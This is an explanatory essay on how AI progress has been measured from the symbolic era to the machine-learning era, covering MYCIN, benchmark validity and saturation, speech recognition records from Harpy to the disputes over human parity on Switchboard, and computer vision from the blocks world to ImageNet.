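# Measuring AI progress across the symbolic and machine-learning eras

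## What are symbolic and learned systems, and how was each judged?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as diagnosing an illness, playing chess or translating a letter. Historians usually date the field from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. From then until the late 1980s, most AI programs were symbolic systems, whose competence came mainly from rules, facts or search procedures that people had written. Most of today's programs are learned systems, whose competence comes mainly from numbers, called parameters, that a computer has fitted to data. Researchers rarely gave the two kinds the same tests, so the field's progress is hard to measure.

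*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016), the text of a 2014 lecture, lists tasks at which machines had matched or surpassed people, from chess in the 1990s to technical translation in the 2010s. Yet no existing evaluation seemed able to show whether current systems were "more intelligent than the AI systems of yore". Some researchers held that only the computers had improved, and no measurement could settle the matter because each test covered a single task. A program built for chess can win at chess and do nothing else, so its victory is poor evidence of an ability, meaning a property that helps a system across many tasks, including new ones.

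As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A single model can now handle a wider range of tasks than any 2014 system could, which answers part of Hernández-Orallo's complaint. The size of the gain is still unclear, because researchers almost never ran the old programs on the tests that the new ones pass.

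### A written rule and a fitted classifier

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections, is a standard example of a symbolic system. It works from rules, which a doctor who doubts its advice can read. One rule is roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on the program's workings, defines as a number from −1 to +1 that modifies the strength of an inference. The program checks the three conditions against the information it has about the patient. If they hold, it records the conclusion and its strength, which other rules can then use.

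Now suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 past infections, each listing the same three observations and the organism the laboratory identified. Fifty of the organisms were gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, and 31 of those were *Bacteroides*. A program can count them and report 31/50, or 0.62. This is close to MYCIN's figure, but it is a frequency, whereas MYCIN's certainty factor is an expert's judgement. Given different records, the program would produce a different number without anyone rewriting it.

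Counting fails once the records hold dozens of observations per patient, because hardly any two patients match on all of them. The usual alternative is a formula such as logistic regression, which multiplies each observation by a weight, adds the results to get *z*, and converts *z* to a probability with 1/(1 + e^−z). To fit the weights, the computer compares its predictions with the known answers, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. A neural network arranges many such formulas in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. AlexNet, which won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, had 60 million parameters (Koch and Peterson, 2024, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*).

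A doctor can read a rule and see how it leads to a diagnosis, which nobody can do with 60 million numbers. But someone has to think of every rule, and may miss one. Koch and Peterson retell the story of a medical program that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because its builders had never encoded the connection between such diseases and sex.

### Methods in between

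The statistical methods of the 1980s to the 2000s are learned systems, but people supplied more of their structure than they do for a large neural network. A hidden Markov model for speech treats a word as a chain of unobserved states, roughly its successive sounds. People lay out the chain, and the computer estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and what each one sounds like. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm picks from the data, and a tree fitted to the hospital's records could closely resemble MYCIN's rule. According to Koch and Peterson, decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of which facts bear on which, with probabilities attached) were in fashion in the 1980s and early 1990s, followed by support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible gap, and in the 2000s by more flexible Bayesian models.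 Neural networks competed with these methods throughout.

Game programs more clearly combine symbolic and learned methods. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he began at IBM in the 1950s, looked ahead using a search procedure he had written, but it adjusted the weights it used to evaluate positions through play. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which beat the best human Go players some sixty years later, are built similarly. Forbus points out in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective* that they combine deep learning (neural networks with many layers) with a hand-built search routine.

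Current language models make the distinction even harder to draw, because they are learned systems that use symbolic tools. They write and run computer code, which is a set of explicit instructions. They also pass problems to solvers, which search for values that satisfy a list of constraints, and to proof checkers such as Lean, which test every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. When Lean accepts a model's proof, a symbolic system guarantees an idea that came from a learned one. Symbolic tools had meanwhile become very capable in their own domains. Forbus describes Amazon engineers using a model checker, a program that works through the possible sequences of events in a design, to find bugs that appear only after more than 30 events.

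The labels "symbolic" and "learned" describe only what a system mainly is, so comparing old programs with new ones does not cleanly compare handwriting with learning. People still choose a learned system's data, objective and test. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (2026), argue that as systems learn more, the human contribution moves, mostly to places that current measurements do not record, rather than shrinking.

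### From demonstrations to benchmarks

For most of the symbolic era, researchers argued for an idea by building a program that applied it to a small, self-contained problem, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, simplified chess positions or the blocks world, a simulated scene in which a program moved toy blocks. *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap* (Epstein, Payne and colleagues, 2018) calls these early benchmarks qualitative, in contrast to the standard datasets and metrics of later decades. Researchers expected their methods to carry over to larger problems, but they rarely did. One reason is that the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. With 30 options at each turn, a program that tries everything must examine 900 positions to look two turns ahead and 729 million to look six ahead.

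The main funder, the US defence research agency DARPA (at first called ARPA), backed people rather than projects, starting with a $2.2 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1963. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to an official history that Koch and Peterson quote, they gauged progress partly from how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grantees reacted.

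Some symbolic systems were formally tested, so Koch and Peterson go too far when they conclude that AI researchers could trade in hype rather than measured progress for the field's first forty years. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* recounts that MYCIN's builders ran a formal trial, found it hard to interpret because it was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment, and then ran a better one. In the second trial, reported in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight specialists judged the drug choices of MYCIN and nine human prescribers for ten cases of meningitis, without knowing who had made each choice. They gave MYCIN an acceptability rating of 65%. The speech program Harpy also had to meet numerical targets that DARPA had set in advance. But researchers rarely used common tests, and no one could rank MYCIN against a rival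 diagnostic program. Many papers reported no tests. Hernández-Orallo cites a count in which more than 60% of the papers at a 1987 conference on AI and law contained no evaluation, compared with 20% in 2011.

By the mid-1980s, confidence in AI's promises had faded, and DARPA wanted to know what its funding was achieving. In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager there, proposed measuring progress through competitions. Teams would compete on a task of military or commercial use, such as transcribing speech, and the agency would score them on data they had not seen. The winner would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In Koch and Peterson's account, the first contest, in 1987, was between a rule-based speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. The statistical system won narrowly that year and easily the next, when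 five more teams took part.

Koch and Peterson see this as decisive proof that statistical methods beat rules. The second result is much better evidence than the first, but both contests compared whole systems, each with its own builders, training data and engineering. The measure was also crude, as the participants knew, because it counted correct words regardless of how much each mattered to the meaning. Still, it settled an argument that had gone on for years.

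The format spread from speech to text search, translation and vision, and researchers began to publish leaderboards, which rank systems by score. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) explains that researchers split the data into a training set, which they can use however they like, and a test set, on which they rank the results. Statisticians advised locking the test set away, but machine-learning researchers mostly put it online for anyone to use. The same book remarks that this worked even though it should not have.

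Koch and Peterson think the field made its most dramatic progress largely because it accepted this arrangement, but they also see drawbacks. In the 1990s a good paper might plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced such plots. Researchers came to place less value on explanations that a person can follow, simplicity and learning from little data. They also valued exploration less, since the safest way to publish was to improve slightly on the current best score. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has replied that preferring methods with good theory over methods that work is like searching for lost keys under the street light because the light is better there. His reply defends accuracy as the main goal, but it does not help with comparing the eras, because accuracy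 tables leave out MYCIN's strengths, such as giving its reasons and needing no training cases.

Benchmarks can also mislead researchers about which methods will succeed later. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recall that support vector machines outscored neural networks in the late 1990s, and researchers switched to them. The scores correctly ranked the programs of the day but did not predict how neural networks would perform with more data and faster chips.

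### What a score can show

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The overall score is normally an average, which Hernández-Orallo writes as the sum of *p*(μ) × *R*(μ) over all items μ, where *p*(μ) is the item's weight and *R*(μ) is the expected result on it.

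The weight a test gives each kind of item can determine which program scores higher. For example, an old program might solve 90% of formal puzzles and 10% of questions in everyday English, while a newer one solves 60% of each. If the two kinds of item count equally, the newer program leads 60% to 50%. If puzzles make up four-fifths of the test, the old one leads 74% to 60%.

Capability means what a system can do across a stated range of tasks, and a score is only evidence about it. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, model the result on a question as the sum of the system's true level, random error, and shifts caused by the question's wording, the program's settings and the surrounding context. Averaging over many questions removes the random error, but the shifts remain if every question has the same style or every run uses the same settings.

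Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Desai (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests measured different things, rankings should agree more within each group than between them, but often they did not. Good models may be good at everything, but in that case the labels on the tests add little information. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks companies highlight when they release a model serve market positioning more than measurement.

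A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduced an index of saturation. The index divides the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's statistical uncertainty to get *R*, then computes e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. On this index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

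That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjust for test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of *n* items as if it had only √n. On a test of 10,000 items where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 94%, the index is about 0.91 with the adjustment, which is very high saturation, and practically zero without it. When they dropped the adjustment, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The index also rises when the top models cluster at a low score, which they define as stagnation. They found no sign that keeping test data private prevents saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

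Saturation matters for long comparisons because a test can't measure differences in ability above its maximum score or below its minimum. Most programs from 1980 would score zero on a test that is hard for today's models, and every current model might get full marks on a test that separated the programs of 1980. Neither test would show how far apart the old programs and the current models are.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

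Both systems have to do the same work, because tasks that share a name can differ. MYCIN asked doctors questions and worked from findings they had already made. A model that reads a free-text hospital record also does part of the doctor's work, so "diagnosis" means a different job for each system. The test items should also be new to both systems. Hernández-Orallo warns that a program can do well on a small public test by recognising each problem and producing a stored answer. Even without stored answers, he warns, researchers build what they have learnt from a test into their next system.

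Test conditions include the wording of the questions, the program's settings, the number of attempts, the tools the program may use and any human help. A language model with a solver and the same model without one count as different systems. All systems should be scored by the same rule or, where people judge, by the same panel, without knowing which system gave which answer. MYCIN's 65% came from the judgments of eight specialists in 1979. Because specialists disagreed about the right treatment, that figure cannot be compared with a percentage from another panel.

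Resources, including computing power, data and expert labour, are the hardest to equalise. Hernández-Orallo suggests that it was really the research team behind the chess program Deep Blue, with the help of a powerful computer, that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Forbus reports an estimate that a person would have to live about 6,800 years to see as many games of Go as AlphaGo did. One can compare what each system achieved with the resources of its own time, or what each method achieves on the same machine with the same data. An old method may look very weak in the first comparison but respectable in the second, so anyone comparing systems has to state which comparison they are making.

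## What do speech recognition records show?

Speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text, has the most nearly continuous record across the two eras. A US government programme set numerical targets for speech programs in 1971, when people still wrote most of the rules. Government agencies have tested machine-learning systems on shared recordings since the late 1980s. The record has a gap of about ten years in the middle, and both the tasks and the measure of error changed.

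### Word error rate

The usual measure today is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with a reference transcript and counts the words the machine replaced with others (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the total by the number of words in the reference, N:

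word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says the ten-word sentence "please send the signed report to my office before noon", and the machine writes "please send a signed report to office before the noon". It has replaced "the" with "a", dropped "my" and inserted "the" before "noon", so the word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. Any reader would still understand the message. If the machine's only mistake were writing "nine" instead of "noon", the rate would be 10%, but the report might arrive late. The rate can exceed 100% because a machine can insert any number of extra words.

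Human transcripts contain errors too. In one NIST collection of broadcasts, the human-typed closed captions had a word error rate of 10.3%.

### Harpy and the targets of 1971

In 1971 a group of scientists recommended a five-year programme, which DARPA funded, to build machines that could understand connected speech, meaning whole sentences without pauses between the words. Reddy, whose group at Carnegie Mellon University built two such systems, recalls in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that almost nobody had experience with them at the time.

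*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists the targets. A system should handle 1,000 words from many cooperative speakers of General American English, in a quiet room with a good microphone and slight tuning for each speaker. Its grammar could be highly artificial and its task narrow. It had to understand more than 90% of sentences correctly, and to process speech within a few times its duration on a computer executing 100 million instructions per second. The group wanted the system to be "demonstrable in 1976 with a moderate chance of success".

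Erman and colleagues reproduce the final results for four systems. A fifth, from the Stanford Research Institute, ran only with a simulated front end. The branching factor in the table is the average number of words that could come next under the system's grammar.

| System | Builder | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 184 | 3 men, 2 women | 33 | 5% |
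| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 22 | 1 man | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% |
| HWIM | Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) | 124 | 3 men | 196 | 56% |
| SDC | System Development Corporation | 54 | 1 man | 105 | 76% |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets. It answered questions about a collection of documents, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. People wrote a grammar of permitted sentences, a diagram of the possible pronunciations of each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A separate program took 13 hours to combine these into one network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence pronounced in a particular way. To recognise a sentence, Harpy cut the recording into short segments and worked through them from left to right, adding up how well each path matched the sounds so far. After each segment it dropped the paths that scored too far below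 the best one, a method called beam search. It typically examined only about 3% of the nodes.

Harpy was mainly a symbolic system, but it needed about 20 training sentences from each speaker to fit its templates of individual sounds. Reddy explains that Harpy also took the idea of a single network from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program that modelled speech as a Markov process, but left out Dragon's transition probabilities. Harpy, which won in 1976, therefore borrowed from the statistical approach that beat a rule-based Carnegie Mellon recogniser in 1987.

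The table is a poor guide to which design was best, because the tasks differed. At a 1977 panel described in *Speech Understanding and Computational Linguistics* (Petrick, 1977), the builders agreed that Carnegie Mellon had used a much more restrictive grammar than BBN. Carnegie Mellon's programs also ran faster, processing ten sentences an hour to BBN's ten a night, so its team had far more opportunity to find and fix mistakes. The grammar can't have been BBN's only problem, though, because HWIM still failed on nearly half its sentences with a smaller vocabulary of 409 words and a branching factor of 67.

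Harpy and Hearsay-II are easier to compare because they were given the same test on the same data. Harpy was more accurate and about three times faster, but Erman and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Harpy's more thorough debugging and its better rules for word boundaries, which Hearsay-II could also have used.

### Why Harpy's 5% is not a word error rate

*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports an error rate of 5.5% for IBM's recogniser on telephone conversations between strangers. This is not directly comparable with Harpy's slightly lower 5%, because the two figures count different things.

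Harpy's figure is a semantic error rate, the share of sentences whose meaning the program got wrong. Erman and colleagues scored Hearsay-II, which did the same task, by counting a sentence as correct if the program produced the same database query as it would have from a perfect transcript. If the program recorded "show me" as "show us", the query would be the same, so the mistake would not count as an error. This measure does not apply to free conversation, which has no database query to check.

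Harpy's builders reported that it got 3% of words wrong, made at least one mistake in 8.5% of sentences and misunderstood 5% of sentences. No fixed formula links these numbers. If word errors occurred independently in seven-word sentences, a 3% rate would produce at least one mistake in about 19% of sentences (1 − 0.97⁷), more than twice the reported 8.5%. Harpy's mistakes evidently came in clusters, which makes sense for a program that could only output whole permitted sentences.

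Even the 3% is not directly comparable with IBM's 5.5%, because Harpy's speakers read aloud sentences that its grammar allowed. If a speaker had talked about something else, such as a family holiday, Harpy would still have searched for the closest matching question about documents.

In a small experiment on Hearsay-II, loosening the grammar raised the error rate more than quadrupling the vocabulary did. With a 250-word vocabulary and a tight grammar, the system misunderstood 5.9% of 34 sentences. Expanding the vocabulary to 1,011 words while keeping the grammar tight doubled the error rate to 11.8%. Loosening the grammar while keeping the vocabulary at 250 words raised it to 20.6%. These percentages correspond to only two, four and seven sentences, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but vocabulary size is a bad measure of how hard a speech task is.

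### Perplexity

Perplexity is a better measure of difficulty. It is the effective number of words a recogniser has to choose between at each point, given what its language model expects. A language model in this sense is the part of a recogniser that estimates how likely each word is to come next, before taking the sound into account. If the model gives a sequence of N words the probability P, then

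perplexity = P^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/5 and 1/100. Their product is 1/10,000, and the fourth root of 10,000 is 10. The recogniser's uncertainty was, on average, the same as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words, regardless of the size of its vocabulary.

Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen isolated the language model's effect on recognition errors in an experiment described in Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*. They changed only the language model and kept the acoustic model (the part that scores sounds), the training data and the test recordings the same. The recordings were sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with a 5,000-word vocabulary. When the language model predicted each word from the previous two, perplexity was 58 and the word error rate was 5.1%. With one previous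 word, the figures were 110 and 7.4%. With only overall word frequencies, they were 742 and 32.8%, and with no language model they were 4,987 and 69.2%. The recogniser's tuning may have exaggerated the worst results, but most of its apparent ability to recognise sounds came from predicting what people were likely to say.

Harpy's task was therefore much easier than its 1,011 words suggest. If all the permitted words are equally likely, perplexity is roughly the branching factor. The comparison table gives a branching factor of 33, while Petrick's account of the panel gives 9.53, probably because it averages over the whole grammar rather than the test sentences. The task seems to have been about as hard as recognising digits, since Harpy got 3% of words wrong on the document task and 2% on strings of digits. *Formal definition*, a page from a 1997 handbook on spoken language systems, says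 Harpy's task was easier than recognising digits, which these scores don't quite support. On what appears to be the same digit task, the error rate rose to 7% when Harpy used general sound templates for 20 speakers instead of templates fitted to each one, and to as much as 11% over the telephone.

Perplexity captures only part of the difference between Harpy's task and conversation. Around 2000, the perplexity of conversational speech was 100 to 150, only a few times Harpy's 33. But Harpy's grammar kept its perplexity low by giving every sentence outside the grammar a probability of zero. A model of conversation can't do that, because it has to allow for whatever people might say, and a single word with zero probability makes perplexity infinite. Perplexity also doesn't measure how hard the sound itself is to recognize, including slurred words, background noise and people who change their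 minds halfway through a sentence.

### Each harder task restarted the curve

When the programme ended in 1976, it had no immediate successor. Petrick reported that nobody on the 1977 panel knew of a government contract for further speech recognition work. DARPA returned to the field in the 1980s, and its tests moved to harder material as recognisers improved. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) traces the sequence from Resource Management, which had a small vocabulary and a controlled grammar, to newspaper text read aloud, then broadcast news, then telephone conversations.

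ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, teaching material from a speech research group, gives typical results from around 2000:

| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 11 | 11 | about 0% |
| Strings of letters and digits | 36 | 36 | 8% |
| Resource Management | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| Air travel enquiries | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
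| Broadcast news | over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20% |
| Conversation | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

Conversational speech had lower perplexity than newspaper text but twice the error rate. Strings of letters and digits were harder to recognize than the Resource Management task despite their lower perplexity, presumably because many letters, such as B and D, sound alike. ISIP says that confusion between similar-sounding words usually matters most.

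A plot of only the newest test from each period would show the error rate rising from 4% to 30% while the technology was improving. Progress is visible only within a single task. On broadcast news, for example, the lowest error rate fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% a year later, according to *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998). Even scores from two tests of the same kind of speech may not be comparable. NIST warned against comparing its broadcast news scores with scores from a related test on searching broadcasts, because the transcripts, selection of recordings and scoring rules differed.

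NIST added meetings in 2002 to a series of evaluations that ran until 2009, according to its *Rich Transcription Evaluation*. *Toward domain-independent conversational speech recognition* (Kingsbury, Mangu and colleagues, 2003) reports that in 2002 a recogniser from IBM, a leading laboratory, had a word error rate of 32.0% on a mixture of voicemail, two-person conversations and meetings. This was 26 years after Harpy met its target, but Harpy could not have attempted this task.

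### The fall after neural networks

The clearest evidence of progress comes from repeated tests on the same telephone recordings. NIST used them to evaluate recognisers in March 2000, and researchers kept using them for the next two decades. Half are from Switchboard, a collection in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and half are from CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

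From around 2011, researchers used deep neural networks to score sounds, and later to predict words as well. Saon and colleagues recall that the error rate on Switchboard had been 14% only a few years before their 2017 paper. It then fell to 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8%, and their own system reached 5.5%. This drop of about 60% on one set of recordings does not directly measure the gap between symbolic and learned systems, because statistical recognisers had already displaced rule-based ones in the late 1980s. Deep networks were replacing another kind of learned system, and IBM's network still used hidden Markov states.

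The Microsoft system that Xiong and colleagues describe helps show where such gains came from. One of its neural networks, trained on 300 hours of speech and using a conventional language model, got 10.0% of words wrong on Switchboard. Training it on the full 2,000 hours reduced the error to 8.6%, adding neural language models reduced it to 6.6%, and combining many networks gave the final 5.8%. Graphics processors also contributed by cutting training time from months to between one and three weeks.

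Researchers who use one test repeatedly may adapt their systems to it. To check for this, Saon and colleagues ran their networks on four other sets of telephone conversations, which they said nobody had used for more than ten years. Their best single network of one type had an error rate of 7.2% on Switchboard and between 9.6% and 10.7% on the other four sets. Improvements to the network lowered the error on all of them, so the progress was real, but Switchboard results understated the error on similar recordings.

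### Did machines reach human parity?

In 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had matched people at transcribing the Switchboard and CallHome conversations. For years researchers had quoted a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced that figure to a "personal communication" and could find no data behind it. They measured the human rate by adding the NIST recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly work without telling the transcribers. One person typed each transcript and another corrected it. The professionals got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while the recogniser's error rates were 5.8% and 11.0%.

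Saon and colleagues at IBM doubted the human figures and commissioned their own. Three transcribers, chosen for their good work on earlier projects, each listened to the recordings three or four times, and a senior colleague checked the results. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Microsoft's measurement | 5.9% | 11.3% |
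| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Three professionals, IBM's measurement, after checking | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM compared its recogniser with the best of its three transcribers and concluded that machines had not yet reached parity. That standard is rather strict on Switchboard, where the recogniser did better than two of the three before a senior colleague corrected their transcripts, and better than one afterwards. On CallHome, however, all three transcribers did much better than both machines, with or without the corrections.

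Much of the disagreement about CallHome came from small words that transcribers left out. Microsoft's professionals omitted "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. People working quickly may skip words that hardly affect the meaning, but the word error rate counts each omission as a full error. There is no single human error rate for a system to match, because the rate depends on how carefully people transcribe. Earlier research cited by Xiong and colleagues found error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful transcription of a similar test and 9.6% for quick transcription.

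Switchboard also favoured the machines. Of its 40 test speakers, 36 also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations, and Saon and colleagues note that their networks were very good at memorising how individuals speak. The training data also consisted almost entirely of conversations between strangers. These results suggest that by 2017 machines were about as accurate as working professionals on one easy kind of telephone conversation, but much less accurate than careful professionals on a more casual kind.

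The Microsoft recogniser matched people's error rate but made different errors. It often confused "uh", which signals that the speaker wants to continue, with "uh-huh", which invites the other person to continue, a mistake people rarely made. These errors reverse what the speaker is signalling, but they added only about 0.2 percentage points to its error rate. The dispute continued into the 2020s. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) reported that a research system had a lower error rate than human transcribers on the same test, while commercial systems still had higher ones.

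### Accents, noise and several speakers

Recognition of clean speech is now close to solved. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), a website that tracks test results, reports word error rates of 1.5% to 2% for modern systems on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Mistakes in the reference transcripts may account for much of the remaining error, so the test has little room left to measure improvement.

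Such a score is a poor guide to how well a system handles a strong regional accent, a noisy street or several people interrupting one another. Laboratory results have long overstated everyday performance. ISIP estimated in a slide from about 2000 that error rates in the field were typically two to four times higher than in evaluations. That ratio is too old to apply to present systems, but the causes of the gap, such as unfamiliar voices and bad microphones, remain.

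Researchers have responded, as they did in the 1990s, by making the tests harder and more varied. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) covered 86 systems from 26 organisations on 12 datasets by March 2026, including long recordings and five European languages besides English. It concludes that no system is best at everything, and that neither a single dataset nor word error rate alone is enough to judge them. It also standardises transcripts before scoring, so that differences in spelling or punctuation don't count as recognition errors. Jo and Wilson note that it also reports speed, which matters when transcribing thousands of hours of audio.

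Recordings with several speakers need a different kind of score. *Omnilingual-MsASR*, a benchmark published in October 2026, contains 297 long videos in six languages and tests nine models that take in both sound and pictures. A model has to write down what each person says, who is speaking, and when each utterance begins and ends. It could get every word right but attribute a promise to the wrong person, and the ordinary word error rate would not count that error.

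## What do computer vision records show?

Computer vision has no task common to both eras, unlike speech recognition, where Harpy and the systems of 2017 both turned speech into words. Symbolic vision programs of the 1960s and 1970s worked out the shapes and positions of objects in three dimensions, while the best-known tests of learned systems measure whether they can name what a photograph shows.

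### Blocks from line drawings

Lawrence Roberts's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (1963), began vision research on the blocks world, using photographs of plain, flat-sided objects on a uniform background. As Mackworth explains in *Model-Driven Interpretation in Intelligent Vision Systems* (1976), Roberts wrote two programs. The first reduced a photograph to a line drawing. The second interpreted the drawing using three models that Roberts had supplied as coordinates: a cube, a wedge and a hexagonal prism. It could stretch, turn and move each model, and join several face to face. For example, it might represent a house as a stretched cube with a wedge on top.

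Trying every combination from every angle would have taken far too long. Roberts noticed that stretching or turning a block never changes which faces meet at which corners. The program therefore looked for regions with three, four or six sides, and used the way they met to choose a model and pair its corners with corners in the drawing. From at least four pairs it calculated H, the transformation that carries the model into the picture. H combines two steps:

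H = RP

Here R turns the model into the actual block, and P is the known geometry of the camera, so the program could recover the block from R = HP⁻¹. If the model fitted the lines badly, the program tried another. Otherwise, it deleted those lines and started on the rest. A small block nearby and a large one far away make the same picture, so Roberts determined the distance by assuming that the blocks rested on the ground.

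Success meant recovering the exact position of every block. Roberts showed this by having the computer redraw a scene from a different viewpoint. Mundy's *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era* reproduces the result. The redrawn scene is good evidence that the program had recovered the shapes, but a single scene does not give a success rate.

Even the later blocks-world programs are hard to compare, because they produced different outputs. Guzmán's SEE (1968) only sorted the regions of a drawing into separate bodies. Its full output might be that regions A, B, C and D belong to one object. Falk's INTERPRET (1972) again produced exact positions and could handle a few missing lines, but it had models of only nine blocks of fixed size. Huffman and Clowes, working separately in 1971, labelled each line as a convex edge, a concave edge or an edge with something hidden behind it. Three lines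 that meet in a fork could carry 64 combinations of labels, of which only five are physically possible. If no consistent labelling exists, the drawing shows an impossible object, so rejecting a picture could count as success for this method. Mackworth points out that SEE would accept such a drawing and divide it into bodies.

The blocks-world work culminated in MIT's "copy demo", in which a robot looked at a structure of blocks and built a copy from a loose pile. This required it to work out what would stay standing. In 2006, Mundy could not readily think of a similar achievement by a modern recognition system. But the blocks world left out curved surfaces, foliage, transparent objects and scenes with several light sources. Its assumptions did not hold in real scenes, so researchers abandoned it after more than a decade without fully solving it. Progress beyond it was slow, and *Some Previous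 Object Recognition Systems*, a chapter from a 1989 book, still describes three-dimensional recognition as largely limited to blocks-world scenes.

### ACRONYM

*The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System* (Brooks, Greiner and Binford, 1979) introduced ACRONYM, a program intended to handle more realistic objects. A user described an object, or a class of objects, as an assembly of generalised cylinders, the shapes that a cross-section traces as it moves along an axis, sometimes changing size. An aircraft might be described as a long tube with flat, tapering wings. The program used rules to predict how the parts would look from a given viewpoint, then searched the image for matching outlines.

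A successful match identified the object and showed which outline belonged to which part. It could also place the object in a subcategory, according to Dickinson's *The Evolution of Object Categorization and the Challenge of Image Abstraction*. Mundy adds that the program could essentially prove that an arrangement of parts existed within stated tolerances.

It is unclear how often ACRONYM succeeded. DARPA and the Central Intelligence Agency funded SCORPIUS, a project that used ACRONYM to look for targets such as submarines in aerial photographs, but the project was classified. Mundy infers that the results must have been encouraging, because the agencies launched a successor in 1993. This is weak evidence, because the successor focused more on detecting changes and building three-dimensional models than on recognition.

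### How the task changed

Dickinson describes how researchers redefined recognition roughly once a decade. In the 1970s they wanted programs to recognise categories from abstract solid parts, and they made the images easier by removing texture and clutter. In the 1980s they gave programs exact three-dimensional models of particular objects. David Lowe's SCERPO could find plastic razors that partly hid one another, but it needed a model of that exact razor. In the 1990s programs compared new images with stored ones, which let them handle complicated surfaces, but only on objects in their training images. In the 2000s researchers returned to categories, which programs learned as collections of small image patches.

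By then, Dickinson writes, the newest programs could not recognise the old line drawings, just as the old programs could not recognise photographs of real objects. This is because a network such as AlexNet takes in a photograph and produces 1,000 scores, one for each label, none of which can express the position of a block. Running Roberts's test on it would require a new output layer and further training on images with measured positions.

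Roberts's program would need at least as much rebuilding to be scored on AlexNet's test. Someone would have to write geometric models of things like terriers and make the line-finder work on fur. Without that work, the program could only pick five of the 1,000 labels at random, and it would be wrong 99.5% of the time. One team's entry had that error rate in 2014. Any program that can't label photographs would score about the same, however well it recovers shapes. A fall in labelling error therefore measures progress at labelling, but not how far later programs have advanced beyond Roberts's program or ACRONYM.

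A modest change to the task can change the score a great deal. In the 2014 ImageNet contest, Google's entry had an error rate of 6.7% when it only had to name an object, and 26.4% when it also had to draw a box around it.

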